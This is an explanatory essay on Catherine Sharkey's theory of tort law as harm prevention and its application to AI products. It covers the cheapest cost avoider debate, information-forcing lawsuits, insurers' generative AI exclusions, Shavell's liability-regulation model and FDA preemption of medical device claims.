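# Catherine Sharkey on tort law as a regulator of emerging AI harms

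## What does Sharkey think tort law is for?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, usually for money. Catherine Sharkey argues that its main purpose today is to prevent harm, which courts do by making the party best placed to avoid an accident pay for it. She holds that while a technology such as artificial intelligence is new and its risks are poorly understood, lawsuits reveal facts that regulators need and give the technology's makers a reason to take care. Sharkey holds a chair in regulatory law and policy at New York University's law school and is co-author, with Richard Epstein, of a casebook on torts.

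### Negligence, defects and two kinds of control

In a tort case the injured person, the plaintiff, sues the alleged wrongdoer, the defendant. The state does not prosecute, nobody goes to prison, and the plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. The parties settle the vast majority of cases before trial. Judges built most of this law case by case out of private disputes, as Ripstein explains in *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*.

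Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, generates more litigation than any other tort. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and good intentions are no defense. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He did his honest best to prevent it but made things worse, and he had to pay for his neighbor's burned cottages.

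Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defects in their products. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack in the glass has a manufacturing defect. If every bottle of that model bursts too easily, the defect is in the design. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users of a danger they would not notice. Most US courts judge designs by the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective when its risks outweigh its benefits. The main alternative is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect.

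Ex ante regulation acts before harm occurs, as when an agency must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. A court that orders the maker to pay an injured patient is instead imposing ex post liability, which applies after the harm. Liability can still prevent injuries, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them, and Sharkey's theory rests on that expectation.

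### Harms against wrongs

In *Modern Tort Law: Preventing Harms, Not Recognizing Wrongs* (2021), Sharkey contrasted this view with civil recourse theory. The essay, published in the Harvard Law Review, reviewed *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), in which John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham defend that theory. On their account, tort law defines wrongs and lets victims seek redress from those who wronged them. Each tort pairs a duty not to injure others in a particular way with their right not to be injured that way, and anyone who suffers a breach gains the power to sue the wrongdoer. They argue that a liberal democracy owes its members law of this kind.

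Sharkey complained that the theory lacks what a judge most needs, an account of which injuries count as wrongs. In their published reply, *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2021) quote her verdict that none of their conceptions of wrongs "ultimately delivers". She granted that the theory has some force for intentional torts, but none in core areas such as products liability. She also found a "fatal concession" in the book: it does not rule out in advance that all the wrongs of tort law reduce to one, the failure to take precautions worth their cost.

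Sharkey built her account around the cheapest cost avoider instead of wrongs. Guido Calabresi, then a law professor and later a federal appeals judge, introduced the phrase around 1967 for the party that could prevent or reduce a harm at the lowest cost. If the law makes that party pay for accidents, the party will take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents.

Lawsuits over stolen credit card data show why the change of theory matters. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, who wrote a history of how tort doctrines change, think merchants should have to pay consumers after a breach because the merchants' carelessness is highly blameworthy. They see less reason to pay the banks that reissue the cards, since the principal wrong was to the consumers. In *Dynamic Tort Law*, Sharkey (2023) answered that blame may be a proxy for the need for deterrence, since merchants can buy better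 security but have too little reason to do so while other people bear the losses. A federal court in Georgia reasoned this way about Home Depot in 2016, writing that without a duty of care, retailers could "turn a blind eye to the ever-increasing risk of cyber attacks". Sharkey would first ask whether the banks' contracts or the card networks' rules have already assigned the banks' losses. If they haven't, there is as much reason to deter a bank's loss as a consumer's.

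Sharkey (2022), in *Products Liability in the Digital Age*, interprets the whole history of products liability as an effort to prevent harm. As cars, then mass-produced goods and then online shopping brought new risks, judges extended liability and gave prevention as their reason. Her example from the online shopping era is Amazon. Heather Oberdorf was blinded in one eye by a retractable dog leash attached to a collar she had bought on the site, and Amazon argued that it was not the seller of outside vendors' goods because it never held title to them. Courts at first accepted this argument. Sharkey (2020), in *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, urged them to drop such artificial distinctions and hold Amazon liable as the company best able to prevent accidents. A federal appeals panel had let Oberdorf's claim proceed in 2019, but Amazon settled before Pennsylvania's highest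 court could rule on the question. In 2020 the Ohio Supreme Court decided a similar case in Amazon's favor.

### The bare-metal turbines

Sharkey opened the 2021 essay with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Five companies had made turbines, pumps and blowers for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work, but much of it arrived as "bare metal" and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans who had served on the ships, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer and died. Their families could recover little from the bankrupt makers of the asbestos parts and apparently believed that the Navy was immune from suit, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn. Sailors who knew of the danger could presumably have worn respiratory masks.

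Six justices sided with the families. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part added later, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this. His reasoning was partly economic. Citing Calabresi, he wrote that the maker of the turbine "will often be in a better position than the parts manufacturer to warn", because it knows what the finished product is. A parts maker may know only that its part could end up in many different machines.

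Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, also cited Calabresi. He argued that a product's maker understands its risks best, so the asbestos makers should warn about asbestos, and that making others share the duty weakens the asbestos makers' incentive to warn. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat if the majority's rule spread.

The Court sent the case back for the trial court to apply the new rule, without finding anyone liable, and declined to say what the rule should be outside maritime law. The method impressed Sharkey. Sharkey (2024), in *Tort Theory and the Restatements*, the published text of her remarks at a Southwestern Law School symposium, stressed that both sides had used Calabresi's framework and still disagreed about which company should have given the warning.

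Suppose, for example, that bakeries use 1,000 dough mixers of one model, and that the mixers injure ten workers' hands a year at a cost of $50,000 per injury, or $500,000 in all. Any one of three parties could prevent all of these injuries. The manufacturer could fit a switch that stops the blades when the lid opens, at a yearly cost of $80 per mixer. The firm that services the mixers could install a guard for $150, and the bakeries could train and supervise their staff for $300. For all 1,000 mixers, the switch would cost $80,000 a year, the guard $150,000, and training and supervision $300,000.

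The standard economic test of negligence, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an injury, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A defendant who skips the precaution is careless when B < P × L. All three parties fail, since each bill is below $500,000. Yet if all three acted, they would spend $530,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm. Only one of them should act, and it is the one with the lowest value of

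C + (1 − s) × H

where C is the yearly cost of the precaution, s is the share of injuries it stops and H is the yearly harm if nobody does anything. With s equal to 1 for everyone, that party is the manufacturer, at $80,000.

Now an engineer testifies that flour clogs the switch, so that it stops only 80 percent of the injuries. The manufacturer's total rises to $80,000 plus a fifth of $500,000, or $180,000. The servicing firm's total is $150,000, so it becomes liable instead. The manufacturer is liable only if the switch stops more than 86 percent of the injuries. Two judges can therefore apply the same test correctly and reach different results, if one thinks the switch stops 90 percent of the injuries and the other thinks it stops 80 percent.

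### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

Goldberg and Zipursky think the split in *DeVries* counts against Sharkey. The majority and the dissent could both invoke the cheapest cost avoider, so they argue that the idea did not decide the case. Kavanaugh's key sentence for the majority depends on the word "often", and in a footnote he left open the possibility that the parts maker might sometimes have a duty to warn as well. Neither he nor Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent, investigated who could prevent the harm most cheaply across the range of machines that need add-ons. They read Gorsuch as mainly arguing that the majority had departed from precedent, and as using economics chiefly to respond to Kavanaugh's economic argument.

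Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that judges could identify the cheapest cost avoider if they tried. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court made therapists liable for failing to warn people whom their patients had threatened, and Sharkey counts the decision as an application of Calabresi's principle. To know that therapists were the cheapest cost avoiders, the judges would have had to compare them with the police, the attacker's friends and the victim's family, among others, under rules that limit what evidence a court may hear. Goldberg and Zipursky conclude that asking judges for such an analysis is "an invitation for them to make stuff up". The simpler Hand formula is also hard to apply. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article critical of the formula, describes lawyers and judges who accept a loose approximation of it as the ideal even though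 putting numbers on B, P and L appears infeasible in most cases.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that ordinary negligence law explains *DeVries* better. If the families had sued under strict products liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, the manufacturers would have had a strong objection that another company's product did the damage. But the families sued in negligence over what the manufacturers told users and what they left out. Goldberg and Zipursky compare the manufacturers to a doctor who recommends a diet to go with a prescription and overlooks the patient's allergy to one of the foods. It makes no difference that the doctor did not sell the food. The hard question for the Court was whether to extend that kind of duty to companies that sell machinery, and the idea of cost avoiders did not help answer it.

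In their broadest argument, Goldberg and Zipursky point to parties who could easily have prevented a harm but whom courts did not hold liable. In one example, a therapist uses controversial methods to recover a patient's memories of childhood abuse. The patient accuses her father, and the investigation fails for lack of evidence, but by then his life is ruined. If he was innocent, the therapist looks like the cheapest cost avoider. Most state appellate courts that have faced the question hold that the therapist owes the father no duty of care, and Goldberg and Zipursky defend this result because the therapist owes a duty of loyalty to the patient. Internet platforms are plausibly the cheapest avoiders of the libels that appear on them, but courts read section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, as protecting them. Goldberg and Zipursky think the courts have gone too far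 here. They would hold a platform liable for actively republishing a libel but not for failing to remove one. They take this distinction from the common law of libel, and no comparison of costs would produce it. Courts also have not made manufacturers pay for every injury their products cause, since the plaintiff has to prove a defect.

Goldberg and Zipursky would let plaintiffs prove a design defect under either the risk-utility test or the consumer expectations test. They trace the first to negligence and the second to warranty, the law of what sellers implicitly promise. They criticize *Genie Industries v. Matak* (2015), in which a worker fell to his death while using an aerial lift. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that there was evidence of a safer design but ruled for the manufacturer because users had reported so few accidents. Goldberg and Zipursky think this required the plaintiff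 to satisfy a requirement from warranty as well as one from negligence, and they blame judges who treat doctrine as a tool for reaching a policy result. An economist would object less to the court's reliance on the accident count, since a rare accident has a low probability (P) and justifies less spending on prevention.

They want judges to practice the older craft of carrying forward principles already in the law, much as Benjamin Cardozo described it in *The Nature of the Judicial Process*. The "fatal concession" does not trouble them because they never set out to supply a master theory of wrongs, which they think judges can work without.

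Philosophers of corrective justice, who hold that tort law makes wrongdoers repair the losses they cause, raise another objection. If liability exists to create incentives, it is unclear why the money should go to this particular plaintiff. Richard Posner, the judge who did most to explain negligence in economic terms, answers that the money rewards the plaintiff for bringing the suit, as a kind of private attorney general. Ernest Weinrib and others reply, as Ripstein reports, that everything a court examines in a negligence case concerns what this defendant did to this plaintiff. Incentives also fail to explain why a passerby has no duty to throw a rope to a drowning stranger, even though hardly any precaution takes less effort.

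### Sharkey's answer

Sharkey conceded at the Southwestern symposium that her framework "does not necessarily point to who wins". In her view, it is useful because it "leads to contestable empirical propositions" on which the parties can bring evidence. She admits that judges now often rely on "armchair empiricism" because nobody has given them that evidence, and that they sometimes get it wrong. In *DeVries*, such evidence might have covered how many of the turbines ran with asbestos and whether the asbestos suppliers knew where their product was going.

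She also brought two California Supreme Court decisions. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a pregnant woman had taken a generic asthma drug that harmed her children. Makers of generics must copy the brand-name drug's warnings, so a better label from the brand-name company would have reached her. The court let the children sue that company even though their mother never took its product. In *Southern California Gas* (2019), a gas leak forced residents out of a neighborhood, and local businesses lost their customers. The court weighed the danger of too little deterrence against the danger of too much and refused the businesses compensation for purely financial losses, partly because such businesses can buy their own insurance.

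In the gas case, judges withheld liability for reasons of deterrence, which partly answers the argument about parties who go free. The therapist's duty of loyalty is harder for Sharkey's theory to explain. She could treat it as a harm to be weighed, by arguing that therapists who fear suits from relatives will treat their patients worse. But a theory that can restate every reason for or against liability as a harm to be weighed will fit almost any decision after the fact, so its fit with past decisions is weak evidence for it. Her position on proof is stronger. A test that divides two judges still has content if better data would bring them to agree, and in the bakery example a trial of the switch would provide that data. The difficulty is greatest when a product is so new that the data do not exist.

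*What is a Tort?*, a 2026 article in the Harvard Law Review, offers an alternative to both economics and civil recourse. It treats tort law as moral but denies that a tort is a wrong done to the plaintiff. Suppose a thorough search shows that Alma is the only owner of a house, a builder then carelessly destroys it, and Bessie turns out to own it as well. The builder must surely pay Bessie, though he could not have been careless toward someone he had no way of foreseeing. According to the article, he must pay because he is morally responsible for infringing her right, whether or not he wronged her.

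Calabresi himself joined the debate. In *On Tort Law's Dualisms*, Calabresi and Smith (2022) argue that each side is partly right. In individual cases, courts mostly redress private wrongs, as Goldberg and Zipursky say. But someone has to decide what counts as a wrong in the first place, and that decision is most often based on society's regulatory needs, and so on a wish to put liability on the cheapest cost avoider. Courts sometimes make this decision, but legislatures and agencies make it very often. The compromise is closer to Sharkey's view of where wrongs come from, but it gives judges a smaller role in defining them than she does.

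Calabresi and Smith add that existing torts also help to form a society's tastes and values, which shape what it regards as cheap or costly. Sharkey accepts this point, which limits what evidence can settle. In the bakery example, pricing an injured hand at $50,000 was a value judgment. If the price were $30,000, the manufacturer with its unreliable switch would again be the cheapest cost avoider, at $140,000 against the servicing firm's $150,000.

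## How can lawsuits produce information about a new risk?

A court cannot compare precautions for a product so new that nobody knows how well they work. Sharkey argues that lawsuits help produce the missing facts.

### From an injured hand to a safety rule

Suppose one of the bakery workers in the earlier example sues the maker of the dough mixer. Before trial, the case goes through discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The worker's lawyer asks for design files, test results and past complaints, and finds a memo in which an engineer warned that flour clogs the safety switch. Nobody outside the company had seen it. A safety agency that didn't already suspect the mixers would not have asked for the memo.

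Other injured workers hear of the case and sue too. The manufacturer now expects to pay damages for injuries caused by clogged switches, so it has a reason to test the switch in floury air and keep count of the injuries. Its competitors have the same reason, even if nobody has sued them. Over several years, one jury finds a warning label inadequate and another decides that a sealed switch would have saved the worker's hand. Manufacturers try different remedies, and the injury figures show which ones work. A regulator can then require the best remedy on every mixer.

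Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, counts this period of experiment among the advantages of tort law. Lawsuits give regulators evidence, and the regulators' rules affect later lawsuits, a cycle she calls a feedback loop. She uses the term "information-forcing" for the pressure on companies to gather and disclose facts about a risk.

### Liability before the rules arrive

In 2023 Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, said the leading developers of large language models wanted regulation but "don't really have good suggestions now on how to do it". Sharkey thinks the remark shows why new technologies need tort law. An agency that writes rules before it knows the risks may hold back a useful technology or lock in bad incentives. If it waits, people face the danger unprotected. Liability can protect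 them until the agency acts, and can also produce the knowledge it needs to write good rules. Sharkey therefore calls tort law a transitional regime.

Sharkey does not want regulators to stay away in the meantime. The FDA took until 2010 to tell 23andMe, which sells DNA tests directly to the public, that its tests needed approval. While the agency held off, the company built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an advantage over later competitors.

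Her historical example of the transition is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the practice was new, critics feared it would contaminate groundwater, and nobody knew how likely that was. The law professors Merrill and Schizer (2015), in *The Shale Oil and Gas Revolution, Hydraulic Fracturing, and Water Contamination*, proposed a set of best-practice rules that would evolve with experience, with liability as a backstop. A company that broke one of these rules and contaminated someone's water as a result would be considered negligent without further proof of carelessness. They stressed that such a system depends on establishing causation. A farmer with a contaminated well has to show that the drilling caused the contamination, which is difficult if nobody tested the water beforehand.

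Thomas Merrill later commented on Sharkey's AI proposal at a Columbia symposium. He contrasted an American habit of "try first, apologize later" with a European one of "regulate first", and judged the American approach superior. By his account, Europe avoided fracking because of worries about its risks, while the United States went ahead and many of the risks never materialized.

Merrill's comparison is an argument against strict early rules, though Europe's caution would look justified if fracking had turned out badly. The comparison gives little support to the claim that lawsuits produce information. People can't sue over a harm that never happens, and Sharkey names no fracking suit that uncovered a hazard. American states had also long regulated oil and gas drilling, so tort law was not the only constraint on fracking.

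Older technologies offer more direct evidence, but scholars disagree about it. Merrill and Schizer suggest that liability encouraged people to gather better information about steam boilers and organ transplants. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, concluded that tort liability in the nineteenth century did little to make steamboats safer or bring about effective regulation. Sharkey noted this conflict in her Jotwell review of the fracking proposal, *Tort as Backstop to Regulation in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013). She also wrote that the debate over whether tort law encourages safer designs, as Merrill and Schizer believe, lacks "strong empirical foundations". Her own essays on AI are open to the same criticism, since they argue mainly from theory and historical examples.

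### What a drug trial misses

Prescription drugs are a better example for Sharkey because clinical trials leave a gap in early knowledge. Manufacturers must complete three phases of trials before the FDA will approve a drug, but the people in those trials are far fewer and less varied than the patients who will later take it.

Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in its trials, and a serious side effect strikes one user in 10,000. Each participant has a 0.9999 chance of escaping it, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

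1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. Roughly three times out of four, the researchers see nothing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case, they would need about 30,000 participants, and a single case would not prove that the drug was to blame. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the side effect.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives a drug manufacturer a reason to keep looking for patterns of harm and to report what it finds to the FDA, which can then demand a new warning. She quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers have better access to information about their own products. The Court wrote that "State tort suits uncover unknown drug hazards", but it was explaining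 its view of the system and had not measured how often this happens.

Very few suits may be enough to produce this information. If only ten of the 100 patients connect their illness with the drug, and only two of those find a lawyer, discovery can still reveal the complaints the manufacturer received from everyone else.

Lawsuits are much worse at revealing a side effect when it is a common illness. Suppose 200 people in every million develop the illness anyway, and the drug adds another 100. A statistician with good health records would clearly see that a million users had 300 cases instead of the expected 200. But the drug caused only a third of those 300 cases, and a plaintiff has to show that it more likely than not caused their own illness. All 100 people harmed by the drug could therefore lose unless something distinguishes them from the other patients. Manufacturers who foresee this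 have less reason to fear lawsuits over a common illness than over a rare one, even when the drug does equal harm.

Sharkey sees more than a "transitional" role for lawsuits. The FDA has regulated drugs for generations, but she still wants drug lawsuits because each new drug brings new unknowns. She also expects the eventual system for AI to combine ex ante regulation with products liability.

### What stays hidden

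Discovery gives the facts to the plaintiff's lawyer, who may not be free to share them. Before handing over the engineer's memo in the bakery case, the manufacturer would probably ask for a protective order forbidding the lawyer to show the memo to outsiders. The lawyer has little reason to object, since a fight over secrecy would delay the case. The manufacturer might then offer the worker a generous settlement on condition that she keep quiet. She would be better off, but other bakeries would go on using the mixer and no regulator would read the memo.

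Since most cases settle, this seriously weakens the feedback loop. It weakens deterrence less, because the manufacturer knows what is in its own files and will have to pay the next injured worker as well. The worker's original complaint is usually public, so an agency can at least learn that someone blames the switch.

Other injuries never lead to discovery. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third, and the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal fees. Suppose proving a design defect costs $200,000 in experts and lawyers' time, and the chance of winning is 50 percent. At a one-third share, the claim must be worth at least $1.2 million for the lawyer to expect to break even. The $50,000 hand injury is worth far too little, unless many workers with the same injury share the costs. Merrill and Schizer similarly argue that when pollution comes from diffuse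 sources or has many victims, deciding each case separately may cost too much.

In the Jotwell review *Products Liability as the Pragmatic First Step to A.I. Regulation*, Ajunwa (2025) doubts that people harmed by AI could always quantify their losses, especially for harms to privacy or reputation. She also worries that developers could outspend them in court and would treat damages as a license to "break things and pay damages later". She still supports Sharkey's proposal as a stopgap.

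Even if courts were completely open, lawsuits would reveal a danger only after it had hurt someone. With dough mixers, a few injuries may be an acceptable way to discover the danger, though not to the people injured. This is much harder to accept when the first accident could kill thousands of people. Merrill and Schizer therefore include the size of the expected harm and the novelty of the technology among the factors that should determine how to regulate it.

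Liability can also make a company reluctant to investigate. An engineer who tests the switch may produce a document that a plaintiff later uses against the manufacturer, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody run the test. Sharkey points out that tort law has a partial remedy. Courts have held that makers of medical products must test them adequately. The Restatement of Torts, an unofficial summary of the law that many judges follow, would also require sellers to warn of a substantial risk that they "reasonably should know" about, even after the sale. Under these rules, ignorance is no defense if a reasonable company would have investigated. But it is harder for a plaintiff to prove what a missing test would have found than to present existing results, so a company may still gain by not testing.

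### Insurers and their claims files

Liability insurers can learn from settlements that the public never hears about, because they pay for them. Abraham and Sharkey (2024), in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*, estimate that liability insurance pays as much as 80 to 85 percent of all tort damages. An insurer with thousands of clients can pool their claims to work out which practices lead to injuries, then charge careless clients more and advise all clients on safety. Insurers and clients both benefit more from this advice when the threat of liability is greater.

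An insurance premium can also influence people whom a lawsuit would not. Most drivers and many very small businesses could never pay a large award, so the prospect of one does little to deter them. A higher premium is a definite cost that they can pay and would like to avoid.

Abraham and Sharkey's best example comes from anesthesia. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists did research that drew partly on malpractice claims that insurers had already resolved. Malpractice insurers used the results to help reduce certain injuries. The claims records led to safer practice, as Sharkey's theory predicts. But doctors had used anesthesia for more than a century by then, so the example doesn't show how quickly such records help with a new practice. Abraham and Sharkey give no figure for the injuries prevented, and they concede that it is hard to know how much insurance has reduced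 losses in general.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence, since people who will not bear a loss themselves may take less care to avoid it. Insurers try to counter this moral hazard by tying premiums to risk. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers, and customers pay for both policies. Geistfeld argues that strict liability for AI could increase this duplication so much that the people the rule is meant to protect end up worse off.

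### Are insurers covering AI?

All of this depends on insurers being willing to cover the risk. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms for excluding generative AI from business liability policies. The broadest, available since January 2026, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

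Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, searched insurers' filings with state regulators and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero a year earlier (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Under such an exclusion, a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job that arose from the estimate.

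These figures count filings, not the customers who have the exclusion in their policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), he said he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

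Some insurers already offer cover for AI risks. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that CFC and others are adding explicit AI wording to professional, technology and cyber policies. Lloyd's of London introduced a product that covers losses from AI hallucinations, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Sharkey gives the earlier example of the company behind IDx-DR, an AI system that detects eye disease in diabetics. The company carries malpractice insurance and promises to cover the liability of doctors who use the system.

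The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, attributes insurers' caution to the size of the possible losses and to how much less insurers know about the risks than their customers do. In its survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries (Carrier Management, 2025), firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, tended to be more interested in buying cover. If mostly high-risk firms buy, an insurer that charges an average price will lose money.

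Insurance exclusions for AI weaken Sharkey's mechanism when she most needs it. An insurer that pays no AI claims builds up no record of them and has little reason to advise anyone on AI safety. A rich company without insurance would still bear the full cost of its accidents, but a small one might go bankrupt.

Abraham and Sharkey recognize that insurers sometimes exclude a new liability until they have the data to price it. Insurers did this with hacking and later sold separate cyber policies, for which premiums grew 61 percent in 2021. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI cover may be following the same path. But when pollution liability grew in the 1980s, insurers added an "absolute" exclusion to their general policies. Even the cyber precedent gives Sharkey only limited support, because Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, whose study she and Abraham cite, found that cyber insurers had focused more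 on containing liabilities and restoring computer systems than on improving security against ransomware.

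## How should courts and regulators divide the work?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay the damages, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay matters because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could never pay the damages.

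Liability leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which is an advantage because they usually know their own operations better than any official does. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay damages, or when victims are unlikely to sue because they can't trace the harm. Courts also have a cost advantage because, as Shavell (2012) later argued, a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court applying negligence law examines a company's conduct only after an injury, and can then look more closely.

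Shavell thought American practice was broadly sensible by these standards. It leaves typical accidents mainly to tort law and directly constrains activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. AI is harder to assign to one or the other because its developers know far more than officials do, but some of its harms may be untraceable or too large for anyone to pay for.

### Two paint factories

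Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out what happens when a society uses both. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest total of x + p(x) × h. A company that faces only lawsuits minimizes something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the company owns. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company spends too little. The regulator has a different handicap. It can't tell which companies are the dangerous ones, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

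Suppose a fire at the Ashby paint factory would do $100,000 of damage, and a fire at the Milton factory would do $4.9 million. Inspectors know that both kinds of factory exist but don't know which is which. If an owner spends x thousand dollars a year on preventing fires, the yearly chance of a fire is 1/(1 + x). Both owners could pay for the damage, but victims sue after only one fire in four.

| Policy | Ashby spends | Milton spends | Total cost of care and expected fires |
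|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9,000 | $69,000 | $158,000 |
| Lawsuits alone | $4,000 | $34,000 | $198,000 |
| One standard alone | $49,000 | $49,000 | $198,000 |
| Both | $9,000 | $34,000 | $193,000 |

With both in place, the regulator can cut its standard from $49,000 to $9,000, because the fear of a lawsuit makes Milton's owner spend $34,000 anyway. But if victims sued after only 16 fires in 100, Milton's owner would spend only $27,000 without a strict standard. The regulator would then do best to require $49,000 again, and lawsuits would no longer change what anyone did.

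Sharkey also wants both systems, but for a reason Shavell's model leaves out. In her account, the regulator learns from lawsuits, so its next standard is better than its last. The model implies that a regulator can usually relax its rules when liability backs them up, whereas Sharkey argued in 2024 for combining litigation with "stringent ex ante FDA safety and effectiveness review".

Approval requirements can produce information too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Sharkey agrees that the FDA's trials generate valuable data, but this weakens her case for relying on tort law first. If nobody understands a product, a regulator can keep it off the market until its maker has done the research. That may delay a useful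 product, but the research doesn't depend on someone getting hurt first.

### Twelve hundred hours or twenty

Sharkey's model for AI is the American system for medical devices. A manufacturer of a high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which it must give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective. In the figures Sharkey cites, this review takes the agency an average of 1,200 hours. A manufacturer that can show its device is substantially similar to one already on sale gets a much lighter review, which averages 20 hours. The figures come from an article she published in 2009, so they say little about the FDA's workload today, but the gap between them helps to explain the law. (New devices of low to moderate risk have a third route, which the eye-disease detector IDx-DR took in 2018.)

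The difference matters because of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval had ruptured while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's coronary artery. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that tort duties count as requirements. A jury that called the catheter's design defective would in effect require a different design from the one the FDA had approved. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

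*Riegel* therefore bars most suits over devices with premarket approval, although patients can still sue under state law when the manufacturer broke FDA rules. The lighter review doesn't give manufacturers the same protection, because in those 20 hours the FDA decides whether a device resembles an older one and doesn't fully judge its safety, so there is no such judgment for a jury to contradict. The preemption clause also doesn't cover drugs, so drug companies face many suits that makers of approved devices avoid.

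### A side effect the trials missed

Sharkey would have courts ask what the agency considered. Under her agency reference model, a claim should proceed if it raises evidence of risk that the FDA has not considered. Otherwise, federal law should preempt it.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, but its trials revealed only dizziness, and the FDA approved it with a dizziness warning. A patient who sues claiming the warning was too mild should lose, since the agency has already weighed the dizziness against the drug's benefits.

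Two years later the manufacturer has 40 reports of liver failure. If it keeps them to itself, a patient with liver failure can sue, and discovery may bring out the other reports. If it sends them to the FDA, the agency may order a new warning. The agency may instead study the reports and decide that a warning would scare off patients whose need for the drug outweighs the risk. In that case, a later suit over the missing warning should fail.

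Preemption becomes a reward for disclosure, because the manufacturer can't claim it without first giving the FDA its studies and injury reports. The weak point is the word "considered", since a manufacturer could bury the 40 reports in thousands of pages that nobody at the agency has time to read. Sharkey wants courts to scrutinize what the FDA did with the evidence, which would catch some of these cases. That scrutiny would not help patients if the agency read the reports carefully and made the wrong decision.

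### Devices that keep learning

Premarket approval works best for a product that stays the same. At first, the FDA approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use. It has since developed the predetermined change control plan, issuing draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

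Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector intends to retrain it for a new camera. Its plan specifies the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover changes the company didn't foresee.

Sharkey notes that such plans still put most of the scrutiny before the sale. Sharkey and Fodouop (2022), in *AI and the Regulatory Paradigm Shift at the FDA*, describe a broader move toward postmarket surveillance, the monitoring of a product's safety after it goes on sale. In pilot projects, the FDA used language-processing software to search reports of drug injuries for patterns. Sharkey and Fodouop were responding to Marks (2022), who warned in *Automating FDA Regulation* that the agency's use of computer models and simulations could lower safety standards and damage public trust. They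 thought this account left out the benefits. But if the FDA could detect new hazards quickly by itself, it would have less need for lawsuits to reveal them. Sharkey accepts that regulators may one day do this work, but says that for now the work depends on products liability.

The shift also assumes that the FDA can act on what it finds. Regulators find it hard to act against a device already on the market, partly because doctors and patients like new technology and agencies are reluctant to reverse their own decisions. *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* recommends making expedited approvals conditional on timely studies after the device goes on sale. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes inspecting AI devices in use when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. Coleman also reports former commissioner Califf's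 view that the FDA can't oversee these devices alone.

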